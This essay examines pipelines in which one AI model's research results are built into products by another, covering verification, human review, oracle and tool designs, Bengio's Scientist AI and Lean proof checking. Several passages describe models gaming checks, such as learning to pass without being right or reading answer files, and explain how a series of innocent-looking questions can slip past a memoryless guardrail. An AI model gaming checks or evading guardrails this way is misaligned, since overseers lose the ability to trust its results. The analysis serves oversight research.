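# Using AI to turn another AI's research results into technology: checking, pace and human review

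## What it means for one AI system to build on another's research

Suppose an AI model finds a shorter way to plan delivery routes. Another model reads a description of the method and writes planning software that uses it. A haulage company installs the software, and the next morning its drivers follow the new routes.

In a two-model pipeline, one AI system, the research model, produces a result, and another, the building model, turns it into something that works. People may or may not review the result in between. Governments and AI companies now plan and pay for parts of such pipelines, which they want to produce materials, medicines and chips as well as software. A building model can repeat the research model's errors, add its own, and finish before anyone has had time to check the work.

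### From a result to a product

The haulage case involves a research result, an implementation and practical technology, which people conflate in ordinary speech. The routing method is a research result, meaning a claim, proof, algorithm, design or measured finding that someone could use to make something. The code is an implementation, or working version, of that result. In chemistry, the implementation would be a compound that someone has synthesised. Practical technology is an implementation that works reliably enough for people to use it outside the setting where its makers built it. The routing software would meet that standard only if it planned good routes for a company its makers had never seen, on a day with roadworks. A handoff is any point at which a result passes from one model or person to the next.

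Most research results never become technology, and falsehood is only one of the reasons. In *What AI math is like*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) looked at a series of recent AI discoveries, including faster ways to multiply integers and matrices, and judged most of them "galactic". A galactic algorithm has such a large fixed overhead that it needs fewer steps than the older method only on inputs larger than any that occur in practice.

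The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, shows how this happens. It is usually computed with the fast Fourier transform, which runs inside every MRI scanner and every mobile phone, according to *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026). For *n* samples, the fast Fourier transform takes on the order of *n* log *n* operations. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that, in the standard theoretical model, the smallest possible number is *n* times the square root of log *n*, give or take arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. The new method therefore saves a factor of about √(log *n*). For a million samples, that factor is about 4.5 (using logarithms to base 2), so any overhead above 4.5 cancels the gain. If the overhead were ten, which is low for a galactic algorithm, the new method would match the old one only when log *n* reached 100, at about 10³⁰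 samples, far more than all the world's computers could store.

The theorem comes with a version for Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a formal proof, and Maier reports that an outsider has already rebuilt and rechecked it. But the theorem isn't a product. Its theoretical model counts only weighted sums of pairs of numbers, while a real chip also spends time moving those numbers around. In *Faster Fourier Transform*, Cook (2026) had already described an earlier OpenAI result on the same problem as faster "in some VERY theoretical sense".

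Other AI-found algorithms have gone straight into use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a coding agent that searches for better algorithms by writing and rewriting programs. FM Logistic used it to improve its routing by 10.4% over a solution that people had already heavily optimised, and now saves more than 15,000 kilometres of driving a year. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google engineers built one of the agent's circuit designs into the company's next generation of AI chips.

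The difference is that the agent produces running code that the customer has already measured on its own task, whereas a theorem about circuits still has to be implemented and tested. The customer first writes a scoring function that grades each candidate program on criteria such as correctness, performance and operating limits. The agent optimises against that score, and in the last step Google Cloud lists, the customer deploys the best program directly in production. However, Google DeepMind's list is a vendor's selection of successes and doesn't count the searches that failed, so it can't show how often results become products.

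### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a claim is true, or that a product meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. Validation means checking that the product does what people need in real use. A product can pass verification but fail validation if its specification is wrong.

The delivery software's specification requires routes that visit every address once, never overload a van, and keep the total distance as low as possible. The company's testers run the program on ten thousand past delivery days, and every route complies. Then a driver reaches the first stop and finds the parcel behind forty others, because the warehouse loads vans by postcode and the specification doesn't cover loading order. The working day is longer even though the routes are shorter. Another ten thousand tests against the same specification would also miss the problem,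 which the testers would have found by spending an afternoon in a van.

The difference between verification and validation matters more when AI models do both the research and the work of turning it into technology. A model can verify a great deal by itself because it has a written standard to check against. To validate the result, it needs facts about the users that may not appear in the research or the specification. A scoring function like AlphaEvolve's is a specification in its purest form, and the search can improve the score at the expense of anything the customer left out of it.

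### From robot scientists to PASTA

The OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science* traces researchers' attempts to automate discovery back to the 1960s and Joshua Lederberg's Meta-Dendral project. The project was meant to do science on Mars, which was too far away for people to direct the work, but the computers of the time were not capable enough. A later program, Bacon, rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but it used data that people had cleaned up for it, which made its task much easier than Kepler's.

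A robot scientist also runs physical experiments. It starts from background knowledge, forms hypotheses, chooses efficient experiments to test them, and directs a laboratory robot to carry them out. It then revises the probability of each hypothesis and repeats the cycle until it runs out of resources or only one theory still fits the evidence. Ross King and colleagues built the two best-known examples, Adam and Eve. Adam, reported in 2009, worked out which yeast genes code for certain enzymes, and the researchers confirmed some of its conclusions by hand. Eve, reported in 2015, screened compounds that might become drugs against tropical diseases such as malaria. Eve's work was closer to a product than Adam's, but a compound that works in a screening test is still a research result and needs years of trials before it can become a medicine.

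The OECD essay also proposes a scale of automation for science, modelled on the one for self-driving cars. At Level Zero, people do everything. The essay places only the robot scientists at Level Four, where the machine generates and explores hypotheses but still depends on people for its initial data. Level Five needs no human input. No level covers making anything from the machine's discoveries.

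In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up both science and technology. He called it a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA, and wrote that it might be "either a single system or a collection of systems". Developers might train some AIs to write papers and others to design and criticise blueprints or manufacturing processes, with "manager" AIs to assign the work. They might also train one AI to judge whether a paper is original and another to judge whether it contains errors, then use those judgments to train a further AI that writes papers.

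Karnofsky expected separate AI systems, each with its own revenue, to take over more and more tasks until some set of them covered everything that used to need a person, without anyone building them to a single plan. If that happens, a two-model pipeline may come about without anyone deciding to run one. For example, a company might buy a research tool and a coding agent from different sellers, and an engineer might connect them.

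### Who proposes and funds such pipelines

The largest public programme is the Genesis Mission in the United States. President Trump created it on 24 November 2025 by an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order covers both research and manufacturing, providing for AI agents that test hypotheses, explore design spaces and evaluate experimental outcomes, and for tools that enable "autonomous and AI-augmented experimentation and manufacturing". It gave the Secretary of Energy 240 days to review which federal laboratories and production facilities could do such work under AI direction, and it requires yearly reports that include prototype technologies and any commercialisation.

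The order sets requirements for cybersecurity, classified material and the vetting of outside users, but it does not require a person to examine a result before a production facility acts on it. The closest provision requires the Secretary to review the "technical and operational standards needed" for AI-directed facilities, but does not specify them.

On its *Genesis Mission* website, the Department of Energy says the programme aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, and describes it as "AI for discovery, not automation". That description is hard to reconcile with an order that asks for autonomous manufacturing. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) describes a platform that connects robotic automation to agents that interpret data from many instruments and propose the next experiments. The trade outlet GovCIO carried a forecast that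 every federally funded researcher will have AI "in the loop" from discovery to the supply chain.

AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported $320 million for projects to begin building the platform. By July 2026 the headline figure for the whole mission was $5 billion (Washenko, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, 2026). Some of that money may have been moved from other research, though Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that it was (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). In October the Department of Energy added $159 million for 12 projects and put the first year's total at 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). Among the new awards, a University of Washington team will build tools to predict and design enzymes, which is research-model work. Fermilab leads a project called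 "Specs-to-Silicon", which will use AI to design chips for space and other extreme conditions and is closer to building technology.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would set its own research questions. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

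Google DeepMind (2025) announced an autonomous laboratory for materials science in the United Kingdom. In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. The company planned to establish it in 2026 and build it around its Gemini models, with a team of researchers overseeing the work.

### What a two-model pipeline is not

In a two-model pipeline, the building model works from the research model's output. If a person handles the transfer, they may only forward a file. When an engineer asks a chatbot for help, by contrast, the engineer picks the problem, reads the answer and decides what to do with it, so every step passes through someone who is at least in a position to understand it.

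An AI that improves only itself is a different case. It produces a better AI, and its mistakes show up first inside the company that runs it, while a pipeline delivers routes, compounds and circuits to people who had no part in making them. OpenAI's automated researcher is mostly a case of self-improvement, because it is meant to study deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). The two cases can overlap. AlphaEvolve's chip circuit is a product in its own right, and it will also run the next generation of models. Karnofsky separated the two ideas for another reason, arguing that PASTA could bring explosive progress even if no system ever rewrote itself.

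Using more than one model doesn't necessarily mean that one AI system is building on another's research. Google Cloud describes AlphaEvolve as using two Gemini models, a quick one and a more thorough one, but both rewrite the same code. AlphaEvolve finds and implements an algorithm in the same step, so there is no handoff where a research result could be lost or misread, or where a person could stop it.

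### Four ways of going wrong

A building model can write correct code based on a false research result. Suppose the research model reports that its routing method always beats the old one, but this is wrong, perhaps because the test data left out rush hour. The building model then implements the method without error. The code passes every test against the method because it does exactly what the method prescribes.

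A building model can misapply a correct result. Suppose a research model develops a method for routing vans that works only where a journey takes the same time in both directions. The research model included this condition in its argument, but the summary given to the building model left it out. In a city full of one-way streets, the resulting software sends vans on unnecessarily long routes.

**The building model correctly builds something harmful.** The result is true, the code works, and the product does what its user wants. Vitalik mentions a rumoured attack on elliptic curves, a widely used basis for encryption, that would make it feasible, though very expensive, to attack some existing systems. Such a result can be dual-use, meaning it has both useful and harmful applications, because it can help defenders identify what to replace and attackers identify what to break. Better error checking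 doesn't prevent this harm, because it only makes the attack more reliable.

**Products can arrive faster than people can review them.** Human review means that a person examines a result or product and has the power to stop it. Running more models doesn't give reviewers more hours. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less time than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. Suppose a reviewer needs one hour to check a day of an agent's work. At OpenAI's August ratio, checking everything would take each person about three hours of an eight-hour day, which is heavy but possible. At ten agent-days per person, it would take ten hours, so some of the work would go out unchecked.

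## Deciding which parts of the work go to models and which to people

The haulage company could get its routing software in four ways. It could give the whole job to one AI system. It could ask a research model for a method and have its own engineers write the program. It could pass the research model's method straight to a building model, or have another model check the method first. Its choice determines who could notice a mistake and whether anyone can stop the work in time.

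### Four ways to divide the work

Giving all the work to one system, as with AlphaEvolve, leaves no handoff where information could be lost or a person could step in. The system that writes the routing code also worked out the conditions under which the method holds, and it may still have the whole argument available. If the code runs too slowly, the system can change the method. But an early mistake tends to survive to the end. A system that leaves rush hour out of its method will probably also leave it out of its code and any tests it writes, so the tests will pass despite the mistake.

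When a research model advises human engineers, someone has to understand the method well enough to program it. An engineer who has been in the warehouse may also remember practical details, such as that the vans are loaded by postcode. But engineers are slow compared with models. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent essayist Gwern Branwen applies Amdahl's law, which limits how far speeding up one step can speed up a whole process. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of trading. The engineers are also likely to become less attentive. Branwen argues that the more people trust a system, the less they check its answers before acting on them.

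A two-model pipeline lets the operator give each model only the access it needs. The research model can read papers and traffic data but can't access the company's computers, and the building model can write only to a test server. The research model passes its results on in a document, which a person can read, keep or hold back. However, the building model has only the information in that document. If no person reads it, the company has no more supervision than it had with one system, and information can now be lost between the two models.

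A separate checker is a model placed between the two, and its only job is to find faults. The operator can reward it for catching errors, whereas a research model is usually rewarded for producing results. A checker is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the research model, or if it sees only that model's summary, which can be perfectly consistent and still omit a condition. No checker will find the problem with the loading order unless someone tells it how the warehouse works.

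### Is a model safe if it only answers questions?

Splitting the work is appealing partly because a research model seems safe as long as it only reports what it finds. The argument is that harm requires action and the model can't act, so its output is harmless until a person acts on it.

People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued about this for years. They call a system of this kind an oracle. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They were considering a superintelligent system whose goals might be flawed, and they found that even an oracle was hard to control.

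Others had described an oracle as an agent that people had shut in a box or had carefully designed to want to be helpful. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky, who was then running the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed starting with a "tool" instead of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ask for another. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, that tools were much safer than agents, and that people should expect advanced AI to take the form of tools by default.

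Whether a research model can act depends on whether the people who use it count as part of the system. A model with no network connection can't carry out its own recommendations, but people consult it because they intend to follow them. People use Google Maps the same way. As Branwen points out, countless drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic and can make it worse for everyone. Many research systems can act even if their users aren't counted. The robot scientists Adam and Eve, for example, directed laboratory robots.

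A wrong answer rarely does harm unless someone acts on it, but the action may already be under way. If a clinic asks whether two drugs it already prescribes together are safe, and the model wrongly says they are, doctors will keep prescribing them and patients will be harmed. An answer can also mislead by omission. Stuart Armstrong, whom Branwen cites, worried that a summary might leave out the drawback that matters most to people.

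Even if both premises are true, they show only that the tool's output is harmless until something acts on it, and that need not be a person. In a two-model pipeline, the building model acts on it, perhaps a few seconds later. Karnofsky took comfort from how easily a programmer can replace "carry out the action" with "summarise it", but whoever receives the summary can just as easily put the missing instruction back. If a tool is connected to a building model that does what the summary recommends, the pair calculates and then executes, which is what Karnofsky meant by an agent.

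Even when a person comes between the two models, they may act on a result without judging it, for example by simply forwarding the research model's file to the building model. The argument that the output is harmless until a person acts on it is therefore reassuring only if acting includes understanding the output and deciding to go ahead. Whether that happens depends on how the operator staffs the pipeline, and no feature of the research model can guarantee it.

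Understanding also doesn't help if the person means harm. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that Branwen quotes, Nick Bostrom warned that an oracle could work exactly as intended and still be misused, because it would give its operator immense power. He thought it could matter a great deal which questions people asked, in what order, and how the answers spread. He also raised the possibility of an oracle that would refuse to answer if it predicted that answering would have catastrophic consequences.

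The original claim is partly right, because a model without access to money, machines or other computers can't misuse them by itself. An operator worried about what the model might do has good reason to withhold that access. But withholding it doesn't protect against false results, correct results misapplied by a model building the technology, or harmful products that work.

### Whether people will stay in the loop

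The company might start with human engineers and a research model that only advises. Branwen doesn't expect such arrangements to last, partly because of competition. The clearest example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters were winning by choosing among moves that the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and the work left for people was preparing openings.

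Chess players could see this happening because every game has a result, but a haulage company has no such record of its engineers' judgement. If the engineers reject a method, the company may never learn whether it would have worked, so it could remove them long before or long after they stop being useful. Karnofsky himself expected people to stop doing some of the review. He suggested that a tool might skip particular review steps when collecting data, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

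Branwen's other reason is that agents learn better. A system that can choose what to look at next avoids wasting effort on what it can already predict. In statistics, experiments that adapt as results come in can gain 50% or more over designs that divide the samples evenly. A research model limited to a fixed set of data will therefore tend to be a worse researcher. This is a good argument for letting a model choose experiments, but a weaker one for letting it run them, because a person can do that and report the results with some delay.

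### Drexler's bounded services

In the January 2019 slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". The longer version of the proposal, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), describes systems that each provide a bounded service, such as translating a text or modelling a protein. Drexler expected many such systems rather than a lone agent or oracle. Together they could do everything people expect of a general intelligence, including developing new services. Agents would be among the products but wouldn't be needed to drive the process.

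Drexler tests the idea on biomedical research. He argues that developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biology, allocating money and managing projects are different tasks, and that developers could train and test a system for each. He says nobody would instead tell one superintelligent system to cure cancer, as earlier writers had imagined when they worried that it might steal resources or kidnap people for its trials. Patients, physicians, regulators and legislatures would keep their roles, because oversight is part of the research and the law already requires much of it. Other AI tools could help them, for instance by describing how a research proposal would affect people, or by predicting which proposals they would object to, so that they could spend their limited time on those.

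Drexler also answers the argument from competition. He expects AI systems to take control where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence and financial trading. In strategic decisions, he argues, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. The haulage company could divide its work the same way, letting a model rewrite the software in an afternoon and giving people a week to decide whether to install it in every van.

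Much of the disagreement between Branwen and Drexler is about which kind of decision research and development involves. Branwen's main examples are trading, drone warfare and chess, where delay is a serious disadvantage. Choosing which drug to test in people is much closer to Drexler's strategic decisions. Still, Drexler's answer works best when review is short. A firm that reviews for a week may lose little to a rival that doesn't, but it could lose the market if it reviews for six months. Current practice partly supports both writers. AlphaEvolve, which improves a program against the customer's own score, looks like one of Drexler's services, while OpenAI's planned automated researcher, which would set its own questions, looks more like Branwen's agent.

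A bigger difficulty for pipeline designers is that limiting each service separately doesn't limit what the services can do together. A customer could connect a service that designs molecules, one that plans their synthesis and one that runs a laboratory, and make something dangerous even if each service stays within its limits. Drexler accepts much of this. He lists bad actors among the risks, grants that such services could be used to build the agents he hopes to make unnecessary, and says that how to keep the combined system from behaving like an agent needs further study.

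### Scientist AI

The most detailed recent design for a research model that doesn't act comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals of its own and the means to affect the world to be dangerous. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could affect the world only by giving probabilities in answer to questions.

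It has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that might explain the data, in the form of causes and effects. An *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions. The world model gives each theory *T* a weight proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data if the theory were true. The prior favours simple theories: every extra bit needed to state a theory halves it, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. To find the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X*, the inference machine should average over all the theories:

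P(*Y* | *X*, data) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × P(*T* | data), summed over every theory *T*.

In practice there are far too many theories to add up, so a neural network approximates the sum.

Whether a model averages over competing theories matters to any engineer or model that builds on its answer. Suppose two theories about a battery additive fit the data equally well. One implies that the additive is harmless, and the other that it has an 80% chance of giving off toxic gas. A model that settles on the first theory will report no risk, while one that averages the two will report a 40% risk.

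Research would be a cycle in which the system proposes the experiments that would best distinguish between its theories, people run or simulate them, and the results are added to the data. This partly answers Branwen, since the system chooses what to learn next without running anything itself. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so that it can't pursue a plan from one to the next.

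Much of this is still a research plan. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for a small network to generate, and that no one had yet shown how to scale them up. In 2026 Bengio still presented the design as a proposal in an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, where he suggested using it to monitor AI agents that people don't trust.

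The paper describes two ways the design could fail. A user could use the Scientist AI's theories to cause harm, for example by designing a biological weapon or writing propaganda aimed at particular voters. A user could also turn the system into an agent, possibly by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, having another program carry out the answer, and adding what happened to the next question. The Scientist AI would still have no memory or goal of its own, but the surrounding program would supply both.

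This second failure is uncomfortably close to an ordinary two-model pipeline. An engineer creates that loop by connecting a Scientist AI to a building model and sending the test results back to improve the next suggestion. Nobody has to be malicious, or even careless by the usual standards of software development.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the system should also act as a guardrail. A second copy would estimate the probability that a question or its answer would lead to harm, taking into account the different reasonable interpretations of the safety rules. If that probability passed a threshold, the user would get no answer. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it guards. The researchers add that technical measures alone can't deal with these risks, and they call for laws and treaties.

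Screening of this kind should stop some dangerous requests. It is less effective against a series of questions that each look innocent. A copy with no memory can't recognise the series unless the operator includes the earlier questions in its input. A risk threshold for each answer also doesn't limit the total risk. If the threshold is a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, and the system gives 10,000 answers that fall just below it, about ten will do harm.

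After an answer has left the system, the operator can screen how it is used only if they also control what happens next. The paper proposes checking an agent's actions as well as a model's answers, so a company that runs both models could put a guardrail in front of the building model and block the harmful step there. This isn't possible once the result is published, because a stranger can give it to an open-weight model, and the Scientist AI will never receive a question it could refuse. In that case, the harm can be prevented only earlier, when deciding whether to release the result.

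### What separation buys and what it costs

Using different models for research and building can make their errors differ. If the research model omits rush hour from a timetable, a building model from another developer may flag the problem, though it may also have the same blind spot. Separation also gives the operator a chance to stop the work while the result is still a document, when rejecting it takes little effort. This helps only if the building model has to wait for approval, and the person who gives it has the time to read the document and the authority to reject it.

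Handing research results from one model to another loses context. A research model may try and abandon many versions of a method before it finds one that works, and the reasons for abandoning them seldom reach the final report. The report may also omit conditions that the method depends on. Suppose a routing method depends on ten conditions, and each has a 95% chance of surviving the handoff, independently of the others. The chance that all ten reach the building model is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a checker rewrites the report in between, with the same losses, that falls to about 36%. A tidy summary tends to leave out details such as the 40% that Scientist AI would give for the battery additive. A checker should therefore attach its comments to the original report without changing the text.

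An operator can recover some of this context by sending the full argument and the data, and by letting the building model send questions back. But the more freely the two models exchange messages, the more they behave like one system, and if the building model also sends back the results of running the code, they form the loop that Bengio and colleagues warn about. A haulage company can accept that, or use a single system and avoid the handoff, because it can always go back to last week's routes. A company about to give a new compound to patients can't undo a dose, so it has good reason to keep the models apart, accept the slower exchange, and pay someone who understands the chemistry to read everything that passes between them.

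## Checking a research result before anything is built on it

Suppose the haulage company's research model claims that each of 1,000 changes to the routing method would shorten the routes, and 100 of those claims are true. The company checks them all, and its check passes 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 90 true claims and 90 false ones, so half of the claims that reach the building model are wrong.

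The trouble is that false claims started out nine times as common as true ones. If half the candidates had been true, the same check would have left 450 true claims and 50 false ones, so nine in ten of the claims that passed would have been true. Judging how far to trust a result that has passed a check therefore requires some idea of how often the research model is right.

The share of false claims that pass a check can also change. If developers reward a research model for passing, it may learn to pass without being right, so an operator needs to know how hard it is to pass each check with a false result.

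### Eight kinds of check

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank the available checks in eight tiers. They ask whether passing a check guarantees that the claim is true, and whether a system could pass it without being right.

Proof assistants such as Lean are at the top because they accept only valid proofs, however persuasive the writing. Tier II consists of pass-or-fail tests that a computer can run, such as whether a coding agent's program returns the expected output, or whether a model's proposed formula for a physical process predicts measurements that the researchers held back. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than passing a proof assistant's check, because a wrong formula can also fit the held-back data and the test itself may be faulty.

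In Tier III the check is a physical instrument or a simulator. A robotic laboratory makes a thin film that a model predicts will conduct well, measures it, and discards it if it doesn't. The measurement shows how well that sample conducts, but not whether the theory behind it holds for other materials, and researchers sometimes dispute what a robot has made. Tier IV covers claims that a reader can trace to a source, as in a literature review. A real source can still fail to support the conclusion. For example, an AI system's report on a chest X-ray can correctly identify a shadow but name the wrong disease.

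Tier V relies on a stand-in for what people care about, such as an internal score or a second model trained to grade answers. A research model can learn what scores well. Tier VI is the judgement of a human expert, and Tier VII is weak evidence from other agents, such as agreement among several models working together. Tier VIII, the lowest, is a model's opinion of a piece of work, often its own. Models judging this way tend to give higher ratings to longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers they wrote themselves. The paper on ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, reports that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones.

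Ding and colleagues rank checks by how independent they are of the system under test. A system can mislead a human expert more easily than it can mislead a proof assistant, which is a good reason to rank experts below Tiers I to III. It is a less convincing reason to rank them below Tier V, because a research model might practise against a trained grader a million times, while an expert reads its report once.

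The ranking also doesn't measure how much a check covers. The routing software that ignored the vans' loading order could have passed every Tier II test.

One research report usually contains claims from several tiers. The routing model's report might include a proof that its method always finds a legal route, a measured saving of 8% on last year's deliveries, and a claim that other cities would save as much. The proof belongs in Tier I and the measurement in Tier II, but the claim about other cities may be only the model's opinion. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked claim tends to make the others seem more credible. A handoff document should therefore state which check each claim passed.

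### What a proof in Lean settles

A formal proof is one that has been checked, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Until recently, few people had the time to produce one. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026, AI systems began to write formal proofs from ordinary papers. Anthropic's system generated a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. An operator can now reasonably ask for a formal proof of any mathematical result.

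The largest trial of this came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. The company supplied Lean versions of many, but not all, of the proofs, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI warned in the release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Within a day it had withdrawn three manuscripts for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026); none of the three had a Lean version.

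The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems with many constraints to satisfy at once. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that even a poor approximate solution to such a problem can be extremely hard to find.

More exactly, take a network of variables, each of which can have one of *k* values. Each constraint links two variables, and once one of them has a value, only one value of the other will satisfy the constraint. Choose any two small positive numbers, ε and δ. The conjecture, now a theorem, states that for some *k* it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of network:

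- networks where some choice of values satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints;
- networks where no choice satisfies more than a fraction δ.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Many results about other optimisation problems follow from the theorem. In a pipeline, these results are mostly useful for showing where the model building the technology would waste time looking for a fast algorithm with a better worst-case guarantee than the standard one.

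The Lean proof established that the argument was valid before people could. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read "without AI help" and its main construction bizarre. By 30 October there was a talk by Moshkovitz on the proof, announced in *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026). A pipeline operator who needed to know only whether the theorem was true would not have needed to wait for the experts to understand the argument.

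The operator would still have to know what Lean had proved. *Palomar* (Tao, 2026), a post announcing a public registry of Lean proofs, lists three things to check: that Lean accepts the proof, that the proof doesn't rely on extra axioms, and that the formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language. Software can do most of the work on the first two, but the third needs someone who understands both the formal statement and the original claim.

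Suppose the formal Unique Games statement mistakenly defined a constraint so that one value of a variable could go with several values of its neighbour. The statement would then be much weaker, and researchers proved a result of that kind in the 1990s. Lean would still accept a proof of the weaker statement.

To show that a problem is NP-hard, mathematicians describe a fast program that translates other hard problems into it. If the definition left out the limit on the program's running time, the theorem would be almost trivial, because the program could solve the original problem by trying every possibility and then print a ready-made network that matches the answer.

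A mistake in the other direction is easier to catch. If the statement allowed ε to be zero, it would cover networks where every constraint can hold at once. A program can easily recognise these by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. The statement would then be false unless every problem in that large family had a fast solution, so the attempt to prove it would almost certainly fail. In general, an attempted proof tends to fail when the formal statement is too strong and succeed when it is too weak.

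Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, includes a real piece of code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

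OpenAI's release included 290 theorems with Lean code, but by Xena's count, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but an operator who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean has checked the main theorem" would have been wrong about one time in eight.

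Checking the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Rerunning a large proof also takes powerful hardware. Anthropic had to lend the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory for the 13 million lines on Fermat's theorem. Lean has also had a bug in the part that is supposed to guarantee its answers, which is a reason to keep it up to date and to run a second proof checker on anything important. But a wrong statement is the more common danger.

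### What published research systems let others check

Most research results aren't theorems, and to check these results an outsider depends on what the AI system's developers release. Ding and colleagues searched for AI research systems, mainly in computing, and examined 24 that could run. Of these, 20 (83%) came with their code, but only nine (38%) came with the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer would need to repeat a run.

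The difference matters because a program that makes random choices may give a different answer each time it runs. If the routing model's method saved 8% on one run and 1% on each of the next nine, the haulage company couldn't tell from the code alone which run the report described. For about two-thirds of the systems, the developers disclosed how they selected the results they reported. The survey's coders didn't try to rerun the released code, so the 83% is evidence only that the code exists.

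Only nine of the 24 systems had a reported method for checking that their results were new. The lack of a check is a smaller problem for a pipeline than for a journal because a company can build on an old result, though someone else may own the patent.

Ding and colleagues also looked at nine closed-loop systems, in which the outcome of one step determines the next. Seven used an internal measure, such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer, to decide what to do next. The developers of an eighth claimed a closed loop but released nothing that showed how it worked. Only CAMEO, a materials system from 2020 with no language model, relied on outside measurements, using readings from real samples to choose the next experiment.

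ChatBattery, a more recent system, had its final candidate made and tested in a laboratory. Under the survey's strict rule, this didn't count as outside validation of the loop because the test came only at the end. A laboratory test at the end is still very useful to someone deciding whether to build a battery. The rule is suited to finding out whether a system that runs for weeks by itself is learning about the world or about its own score.

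These figures are rough, and the count of one in nine could change with a different reader. A second person labelled ten of the systems from abstracts alone, and agreed with the first on 90% of labels for released materials, but on 60% for novelty checks and only 50% for the level of autonomy. A system can also have good evidence without being open. CAMEO, the one system with outside validation, is listed as having released no code, prompts, seeds or traces.

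### Google's audit of 75 generated papers

Besides counting released files, an operator can audit the results automatically. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), from Google, describes such an audit and a prototype that carries out research and writes papers. Meng and Pfister applied the audit to 75 papers by their own system and rival systems, on five problems in making computer systems run more efficiently.

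The audit first reruns the submitted code and compares the new score with the one in the paper. Science One's scores all matched. Next it inspects the code for cheating, such as reading the answer file or exploiting the way the task calculates its score. A method that did either would score well but be useless to build. Science One also did best on this check.

The audit then looks up every reference in scholarly databases. Science One cited no nonexistent papers, because it takes every reference from a database search and never from the model's memory. In the worst rival, 21% of references were made up. The lookup shows that a paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it.

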